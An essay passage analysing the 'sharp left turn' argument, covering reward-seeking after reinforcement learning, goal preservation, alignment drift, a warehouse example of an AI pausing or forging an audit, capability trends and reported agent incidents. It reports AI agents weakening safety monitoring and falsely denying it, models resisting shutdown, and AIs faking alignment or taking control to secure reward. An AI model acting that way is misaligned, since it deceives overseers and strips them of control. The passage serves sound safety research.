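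At least one attempt to replicate the effect has failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on how developers train a model, and perhaps on the amount of reinforcement learning or the model's capability.

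Evidence from another developer is closer to the o3 result. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished easy-to-hack training environments from harder ones, and the distinction grew during training. When researchers intervened against the model's internal representation of the grader, the model acted differently and earned less reward, so the representation was affecting its behaviour.

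Reinforcement learning can also spread good traits. OpenAI trained models on realistic scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility, and reported broad improvements in alignment. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reports similar results with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, after 100 training steps. The model improved on subjects the training hadn't covered and was harder to corrupt by asking it to play a bad character. The results were much weaker on other models, which the researchers attribute mainly to the quality of their own training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

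The claim that nothing in training favours good goals therefore depends on what developers reward. If they reward corrigibility alongside ability, training does favour corrigibility, though a model could still learn only to appear corrigible to the grader.

### How dangerous would the new goals be?

An AI that seeks reward is much less ambitious than one that wants to fill the universe with paperclips. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses a wider family of fitness-seeking motives, in which an AI cares about doing well in training and evaluation. One such AI might want a high score on its current task, another might want training to reinforce each of its actions, and a third might want its developers to deploy it.

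An AI with one of these motives would be easier to manage than one that was secretly planning to take over. Developers may be able to satisfy it easily by giving it a high score. Copies of it wouldn't necessarily cooperate, because each would care about its own reward and might report another copy to get it. It would also tend to misbehave early, while developers could still notice, because an AI that cares only about its current task gains nothing by waiting years.

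Goal replacement could therefore happen without causing the catastrophe that Soares predicts. But Redwood Research still sees an enormous risk from such AIs once they are far more capable than people. At some point, taking control might become the most reliable way for an AI to guarantee its reward. The unintended goal it acquired in training would then give it an instrumental reason to take control.

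A less dramatic danger could arrive sooner if developers rely on AIs to do safety research. An AI that cares only about passing checks will do work that looks good but may not be. Safety research is hard to check, whereas developers can often run a new method to see whether it makes a model more capable. AI labour could therefore speed up capabilities more than safety, making it harder for people to repair alignment in time, as they would need to do to prevent a sharp left turn from ending badly.

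These motives might also change after training has ended. An AI working on a very ambitious task might adopt a long-term goal, then pass it on to other copies through shared memory or documents. The goal would have to arise only once to spread. A character trait has already spread in a comparable way, when xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler" for a period on the social network X. Tests at the start of deployment could miss such a change, which would replace the AI's goals without any further training by the developers.

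Redwood Research acknowledges that all this is speculative. According to its *Fitness-Seekers*, it is also far from certain that training will produce such motives, because techniques like inoculation prompting can let a well-meaning AI score nearly as well as one that cares only about its score.

### Is pretraining the safer influence?

Byrnes argued in February 2026 that current models behave decently largely because they learned from human writing and imitate how people act. He doesn't expect stronger reinforcement learning to preserve that decency, because it selects actions for their results.

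If Byrnes is right, pretrained dispositions are safer than those produced by later training, and reverting to them would sometimes be good. A model that had become ruthless through reinforcement learning would improve if it went back to imitating ordinary people. Developers who feared reversion would want later training to have a stronger influence on the model, but Byrnes's argument gives them a reason to worry about how strong that influence becomes.

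The experiments give this view partial support. In a run that trained only for capabilities, the late o3 snapshot broke its promise far more often than not. The models that Tice and colleagues pretrained on stories of well-behaved AIs also got somewhat worse after preference training. However, their model pretrained on ordinary web text improved, as did GPT-OSS-20B after reinforcement learning on truthfulness and corrigibility. A developer can make either stage of training better or worse by changing the text or the rewards.

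Byrnes's argument is mainly about AIs shaped by much stronger reinforcement learning, with little influence from imitation. Today's results can suggest which way training is pushing, but not how much decency would remain in such AIs. His argument is becoming more relevant because leading developers are greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning. Soares expected many of an AI's capability gains to come from outside training, which would leave its goals unchanged. With more reinforcement learning, many of the gains instead come from a process that can change what a model pursues.

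### Would an AI protect its goals?

An AI that understood its situation would have an instrumental reason to try to keep further training from changing its current goals. Preserving those goals would help its developers if the goals were good.

*Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* suggests that a sharp left turn could even be a good thing. If training could alter an AI's goals at every level of intelligence, developers would have to keep those goals aligned as it became vastly more intelligent than they were. If the AI instead became able to protect its goals early on, developers would only have to get them right in a system slightly more intelligent than people. That would still be very hard, but perhaps not as hard.

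The same post lists several ways the AI could fail. It might try to manipulate its own training, make a mistake, and end up with a subtly different goal. It might create other agents that it couldn't coordinate, or impulsively build a more powerful successor with the wrong goals. It might also misunderstand what it really wants and make the misunderstanding permanent. The author suggests that developers could stop training the AI once the turn begins and let it improve itself, which would remove one source of change but leave the AI with a lot of freedom. The author later became less confident that human values had survived humanity's own turn, which had been the main example of goals lasting.

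Krakovna and her colleagues published a plan that relies on the same idea. Before the turn, developers would search for a model that has beneficial goals and enough situational awareness to think about them, which means it understands what it is and how it is being trained. The model would then preserve those goals through the turn, with some help from people. The developers' tools for inspecting and correcting the model might stop working during the transition, but the plan could still succeed if the model managed it well.

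The model has to acquire beneficial goals before it acquires situational awareness. If it understands its training while its goals are still bad, it has a reason to behave well until training ends so that those goals aren't changed. Developers would therefore have to monitor both its goals and its awareness, and restart training if awareness came first, which might cost more than they were willing to pay.

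The model also has to be able to think about its goals before its other abilities take off. If all these abilities arrived together, it would have no time to prepare. Krakovna and her colleagues think some reflection will probably come earlier, because predicting how one's goals might change is easier than achieving them. A model that foresaw a harmful change might avoid the new ways of thinking that would cause it. But developers who wanted to train it further could do so whatever it preferred.

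Human history is only weak evidence that the plan would work. People kept caring about relationships and social status after they developed language and writing, but this may be because selection continued to favour those concerns rather than because anyone deliberately protected them. An AI's old goals would have no such reinforcement if further training stopped rewarding them.

How precisely the model must preserve its goals depends on what kind of agent it becomes. If the turn produced an agent that relentlessly maximized a single measure, a small error in its goals could ruin the outcome. Krakovna and her colleagues doubt the turn would produce such an agent, since people became better at planning and still have many inconsistent wishes. In reply to the reader who thought old goals would generalize badly, Krakovna agreed that much depends on the model having beneficial goals before the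 turn. She expected that a model which really wanted to help people would ask them how its goals should apply in new circumstances.

An AI that can't refuse training can still protect its goals by behaving as the training rewards. Training would then be less likely to change it. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by the researchers behind the o3 experiments, suggests that the strongest case for thinking reward-seeking makes an AI harder to correct during training involves an AI that pleases its overseers now to accomplish something else later. Whether reward-seeking models are harder to align is still an open question.

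## What would tell the mechanisms apart, and have recent capability gains tested them?

If an AI that used to accept shutdown began to resist it, the resistance might look the same whichever mechanism caused it. But the mechanisms differ in when the failure should start, which models should show it, and what else should change at the same time.

| Mechanism | Does failure grow with capability? | Does it look alike across models? | Do the AI's goals change? | Can it appear without further training? |
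|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversion | Only if capability takes the AI into unfamiliar situations | Yes, among models with similar pretraining text | Earlier dispositions return | Yes, in unfamiliar situations |
| Instrumental override | Yes, and often abruptly | Yes, even among models with different goals | No | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralization | Yes, if new skills let the AI serve its learned goal without serving the intended one | Not necessarily, since models can learn different wrong goals | No | Yes |
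| Goal replacement | It grows with the amount of capability training | Only if the training rewards similar things | Yes | Usually not |

The last column is the easiest to check. Developers can make a model more capable without changing its parameters, for example by giving it more time to think or better tools. If a restraint then fails, further training can't be the cause. Developers can also compare saved copies from different points in one training run, as researchers did when they measured reward-seeking in o3.

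Comparing different models gives only limited evidence about which mechanism is at work. Override should make very different models lose the same restraints. But reversion and goal replacement could also make leading developers' models fail alike, because these developers pretrain on much of the same text and reward many of the same tasks. Researchers would have to vary the pretraining text on purpose, and so far they have mostly done that with small models.

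Goals are the hardest to observe, because an AI's behavior can change a lot while its goals stay the same. Researchers would need to give the AI choices that don't involve any restraint and see whether it still prefers the same outcomes.

### A warehouse and its audit

Suppose an AI runs a warehouse. Its goal is to fill orders, but its developers have trained it never to pause the nightly stock audit, which takes up time it could spend on orders. The AI treats pausing the audit as equivalent to a fixed loss of 10 units' worth of orders. Its gain from pausing depends on how much it can do with the extra time. A weak AI would gain 2 units, a better one 8 and a very capable one 40. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

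| AI and situation | Gain from pausing | Gain minus cost | Override | Reversion | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 2 | −8 | Leaves audit on | Pauses it on 2% of nights | Leaves audit on |
| Better AI | 8 | −2 | Leaves audit on | Pauses it on 2% of nights | Leaves audit on |
| Very capable AI | 40 | +30 | Pauses it | Pauses it on 2% of nights | Pauses it |
| Very capable AI, quiet night | 2 | −8 | Leaves audit on | Pauses it on 2% of nights | Pauses it |

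Override occurs once the gain exceeds 10. The weak AI and the better AI have equally clean records, although the better AI's gain is four times as large. Doubling the threshold to 20 would not change the result, since a gain of 40 still exceeds it. Developers might get a warning if the better AI could misjudge its gain by 3 units either way, because it would sometimes expect 11 instead of 8 and pause the audit.

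The example depends heavily on the AI giving the harm of pausing the audit the same weight, 10, each time. An AI that cared about what the audit protects might see more of that harm as it became more capable. If the weights were 15, 60 and 300 instead, it would never pause the audit.

For reversion, suppose that on 5% of nights the AI meets a situation so unfamiliar that its preference training no longer guides what it does, and that its pretrained dispositions lead it to pause the audit on 40% of those nights. It would pause the audit on 2% of all nights, however much it gains by doing so. If greater capability led it into unfamiliar situations on half of all nights, that rate would rise to 20%. The failure would then become more common as capability grew, but it would still be equally common on busy and quiet nights.

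Goal misgeneralization requires a different training history. Suppose the developers wanted the AI to care about having a real audit, but it learned to care about avoiding complaints from the auditors. In training, the auditors complained whenever the audit stopped, so the two goals led to the same behaviour. Once the AI is capable enough to forge an audit report, it expects no complaints if it pauses the audit, so its goal no longer gives it a reason to keep the audit running.

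On a busy night, the very capable AI does the same thing under override and goal misgeneralization. On a quiet night, it pauses the audit under goal misgeneralization but leaves it on under override, because a gain of 2 doesn't outweigh a loss of 10. Developers could therefore learn more from offering a capable AI a small temptation than a large one.

Under goal replacement, further training in filling orders would have made the AI stop caring about the audit. It too would pause the audit on a quiet night. To distinguish this from goal misgeneralization, developers could take a copy saved before that training and give it a ready-made forged report, so that lack of skill couldn't explain its good behaviour. The copy would use the report if it had always cared only about complaints, but not if it had cared about the audit.

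### Drift

An AI might also gradually become misaligned without anything pushing it towards a particular goal. In November 2025 Clymer and colleagues examined what they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which holds that an aligned AI will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if developers keep selecting for good behaviour with fixed and unreliable measures.

In their illustration, developers give an agent a long-term memory so that it can study new research topics for months. As the memory grows, the agent's attitudes shift, sometimes because it has thought about moral philosophy and sometimes for no reason it can identify. Developers correct only the shifts they can detect, so hidden misalignment becomes more common over time.

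The argument for drift is that being aligned to a specification is an unusual arrangement, so random changes to an AI should tend to destroy it, much as random motion spreads heat out of a warm pot in a cold room. But Clymer and colleagues point out that being misaligned while evading every detector is also unusual, so random changes should destroy that too. For drift to favour hidden misalignment, something more would have to be true, for example that there are many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned. They knew of no experiment that had tested this.

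They also built two toy models, one of which simulated 10,000 agents that differed in how likely they were to drift and how easily developers could catch them. Alignment declined surprisingly slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of selection rounds, so going from 100 rounds to 1,000 reduced it about as much as going from 10 to 100. Selection removed the agents that drifted quickly and left the steadier ones. But when few of the starting agents were steady, much more misalignment accumulated before drift slowed.

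The other toy model had four adjustable numbers and represented a system whose training included a misalignment detector. Each correction made the system more aligned and the detector slightly less reliable. In a real model, fooling the detector might require distorting concepts that the model needs for its work. When the researchers added a penalty to represent this, alignment no longer fell to zero.

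Their experiments on real models were inconclusive. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, then gave them scenarios in which following the law conflicted with self-preservation. In one, a government was considering compulsory off-switches for AI, and the model could give lobbyists either accurate advice or misleading arguments that would protect its own freedom to operate. The Llama model drifted very little. GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so, which the hypothesis doesn't predict, and the researchers couldn't explain why the two models differed.

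They guess that drift won't happen or won't matter much. The misalignment they had seen mostly resembled characters learned in pretraining or behaviour that training had rewarded, with little sign of models stumbling on new goals and pursuing them through instrumental strategies. They also cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose developers hadn't trained it to be harmless or honest. If alignment decayed by default, the model's written reasoning should have shown more signs of coherent misalignment, but it was mostly benign.

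That is some evidence against override in 2025 models, but the researchers expected instrumental incentives to become more important in more powerful systems. Drift depends on how many times an AI has changed rather than on how capable it is. It would therefore explain a sharp left turn only if becoming more capable involved many changes, as it would for an AI that kept learning from its own discoveries.

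### When would the turn have begun?

Recent gains test the sharp-left-turn argument only if abilities have begun to work far outside training. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes's criterion is that an AI must generate new ideas, select the good ones, and accumulate them, building each on the last, as human science and evolution do. An AI that could do this without human help could go arbitrarily far beyond existing human knowledge.

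Byrnes distinguishes two kinds of selection. One relies on new evidence from outside, such as an experiment, a test that a program must pass, or a proof assistant (software that checks each step of a formal proof). The other relies on what he calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else one knows. Mathematicians built most of modern mathematics by discernment, long before proof assistants existed. People still have to rely on it in law, military strategy and moral philosophy, where no software can certify an answer. Discernment improves with practice, even if nobody supplies the right answers.

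An AI could meet the criterion with either kind of selection or a mixture of the two. However, Byrnes thinks discernment limits progress in most of the fields he cares about, because it determines which evidence is worth collecting and what to conclude from it. He rejects counting an AI's new experiments as a way to measure how far it has gone beyond human knowledge.

In January 2025 he judged that publicly available models didn't meet the criterion to any significant degree. A model could often tell that an idea was wrong, but unless its developers trained it further, the correction lasted only as long as the text it was working with. By contrast, a person who notices a mistake changes what they believe, and the next edition of a textbook leaves the mistake out.

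### How far have abilities gone?

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled human needs. The tasks are mostly in software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

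The growth has been fast but fairly steady. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (August 2025) estimated a doubling time of 135 days for that year and about 185 for the year before, and saw no very large jumps. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says a January forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026 already seemed much too low in March, after one model had reached about 12 hours. November's 27 hours is close to that forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

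The exact length of the time horizons is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons. Equal multiples of the time horizon also aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take 30. A small gain in ability could therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, so a sudden rise in the time horizon doesn't necessarily mean a sharp turn in anything else.

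Mathematics has changed more. When Byrnes was writing, no AI had proved a long-standing conjecture on its own. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof was 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a proof assistant, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. The month before, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how hard it is to find approximate answers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes an expert who had spent years on the conjecture as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

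Soares forecasts that an AI will master fields without explicit training for its greatest feats, as humans reached the Moon without evolving to build rockets. The new proofs partly match this forecast. AI produced new ideas of the highest quality, and these went beyond its training examples, since nobody could have trained a model on the proof of an unproved conjecture. But developers had trained intensively for mathematics, where selection is unusually easy because Lean can check the results.

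Models do much worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful, and that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are good tests of discernment, though METR has only a few of them. Models are improving on such tasks too. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

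Other evidence also suggests progress has been uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. Epoch AI also tried six models on tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

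Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Faisal, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. These are short for companies whose models prove famous theorems, but ordinary work, unlike theorem proving, rarely comes with a clear problem and a way to check the solution.

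Accumulation is happening mainly through AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company's data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes METR's main finding that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

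When an AI helps build its successor, its ideas can outlast a single conversation. But people at Anthropic still take part in the research, and nobody knows how quickly the process would accelerate without them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the process into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour makes the whole research effort more productive, and that productivity yields better models. A doubling of speed without a matching speed-up in computing power counts against the idea that extra labour is nearly useless when computing power is short. Davidson thinks such a shortage could still slow progress later. He expects fully automating AI research to make progress two to three times faster even if the process didn't keep accelerating.

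Current systems therefore meet Byrnes's criterion only in part. They generate ideas that experts consider new, they choose well among ideas where software or experiments can check the answer, and their results accumulate with people's help. They come closest in formal mathematics and programming. If discernment is as important as Byrnes thinks, they still lack much of what the argument assumes, but the improvement on METR's evaluation-design task is a reason to doubt that this gap will last.

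### How far has alignment gone?

If alignment had kept pace over the same period, training in good behaviour should have worked in situations unlike those it covered, and some of it did. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tested whether older Claude models would misbehave when faced with fictional dilemmas. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

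Training directly on cases like those in the test worked less well. It improved the model's score on the test but not its behaviour in separate audits. We would expect this if the test-like cases were consistent with several motivations and advice to many different people was consistent with fewer. The result suggests that goal misgeneralization is a real problem for current models and that developers can reduce it by choosing what to teach.

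Lindsey (2026), who leads work at Anthropic on understanding what happens inside its models, is less encouraging. He wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods can work far from their training examples, since Lindsey is describing how such efforts often turn out.

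Failures have also occurred in ordinary use. *Fortune* reported that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. ABC News described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. Lindsey mentions AI systems, including Claude, that attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

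Someone who believed in instrumental override would predict these incidents, since monitoring is an obstacle for an agent with almost any goal. But other mechanisms fit them too. OpenAI thought the monitoring cases might be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation. Reinforcement learning may have taught the agents to get past obstacles, as Palisade suspected it had taught the models that resisted shutdown. That would be closer to goal replacement, or simply a rewarded habit. An agent might also have misunderstood its instructions, though that wouldn't explain the false denial.

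As in the warehouse example, investigators could rerun a case with less for the agent to gain from disabling the monitor. If the agent disabled it just as often, a cost-benefit calculation would be an unlikely explanation. They could also put earlier snapshots of the model in the same situation to see whether the tendency grew during training. Investigators can't answer these questions from a list of incidents. They can't even tell from one whether alignment is getting worse, because companies now run far more agents on longer tasks, and the number of failures would rise even if the failure rate stayed constant.

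Failures are also becoming harder to investigate. Researchers often learn why a model acted by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. His team is therefore working on ways to inspect models' internal activity directly. If those methods don't improve quickly enough, researchers may find more failures whose mechanism they can't identify.

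### Can anything test the argument in time?

Soares discounted models' skill at moral questions. He also expected systems to score better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, and thought this would create a false sense of security. In his analogy, chimpanzees are better than squirrels at learning from human cues, but that doesn't make a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence any more likely to give up its hunger drive once it understands what natural selection favours.

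People who expect alignment to last also predict good scores, so the scores can't show who is right. This makes Soares's position consistent, but it also means that most of the evidence developers collect can't count against it. He thinks most of the advance evidence he expects is already available.

He never specified which capability thresholds might change his mind, so it is unclear whether proving the Riemann hypothesis was one of them. A full superintelligence that stayed aligned would convince him, though he notes this would come too late to affect what he works on. He said a better technical understanding of intelligence might also persuade him, and research like Lindsey's could contribute to that.

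Karnofsky's somewhat more definite test is whether AIs often lead work worthy of *Science* or *Nature* while doing nothing comparable in alignment research. The new mathematics goes a long way towards meeting the first condition. The second is harder to judge. Models did badly on METR's evaluation-design task, a small piece of safety research, but they might have failed because the work is hard to check rather than because alignment requires a dangerous kind of thinking.

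Recent gains are a weaker test of override than they look, because an AI can become far more capable without having more to gain from breaking its restraints. A model that is proving a theorem gains little by avoiding shutdown or taking over a data centre. It is like a very capable AI on a quiet night in the warehouse example, with a gain of 2 and a cost of 10. The theorem-proving model's good behaviour is evidence that mathematical ability alone doesn't undo alignment, which matters because some versions of the argument treat thinking well and pursuing goals well as one skill. It is much weaker evidence about an agent that runs for weeks inside a company's systems, where monitoring and access limits do get in its way.

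The individual mechanisms are easier to test than the whole argument. Developers can already vary how much a model gains from breaking a restraint, increase its ability without retraining it, and compare saved copies. If failures became more common as models had more to gain, across several companies' models and with no further training, that would be good evidence for instrumental override well before any catastrophe. If failures instead appeared after particular training runs, goal replacement would be more likely.

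However, such experiments can't safely include a real chance to escape human control, and a capable model may behave well in a simulated one because it recognizes the simulation and has nothing to gain by misbehaving. As models get better at noticing tests, their good behaviour in tests becomes weaker evidence against override.
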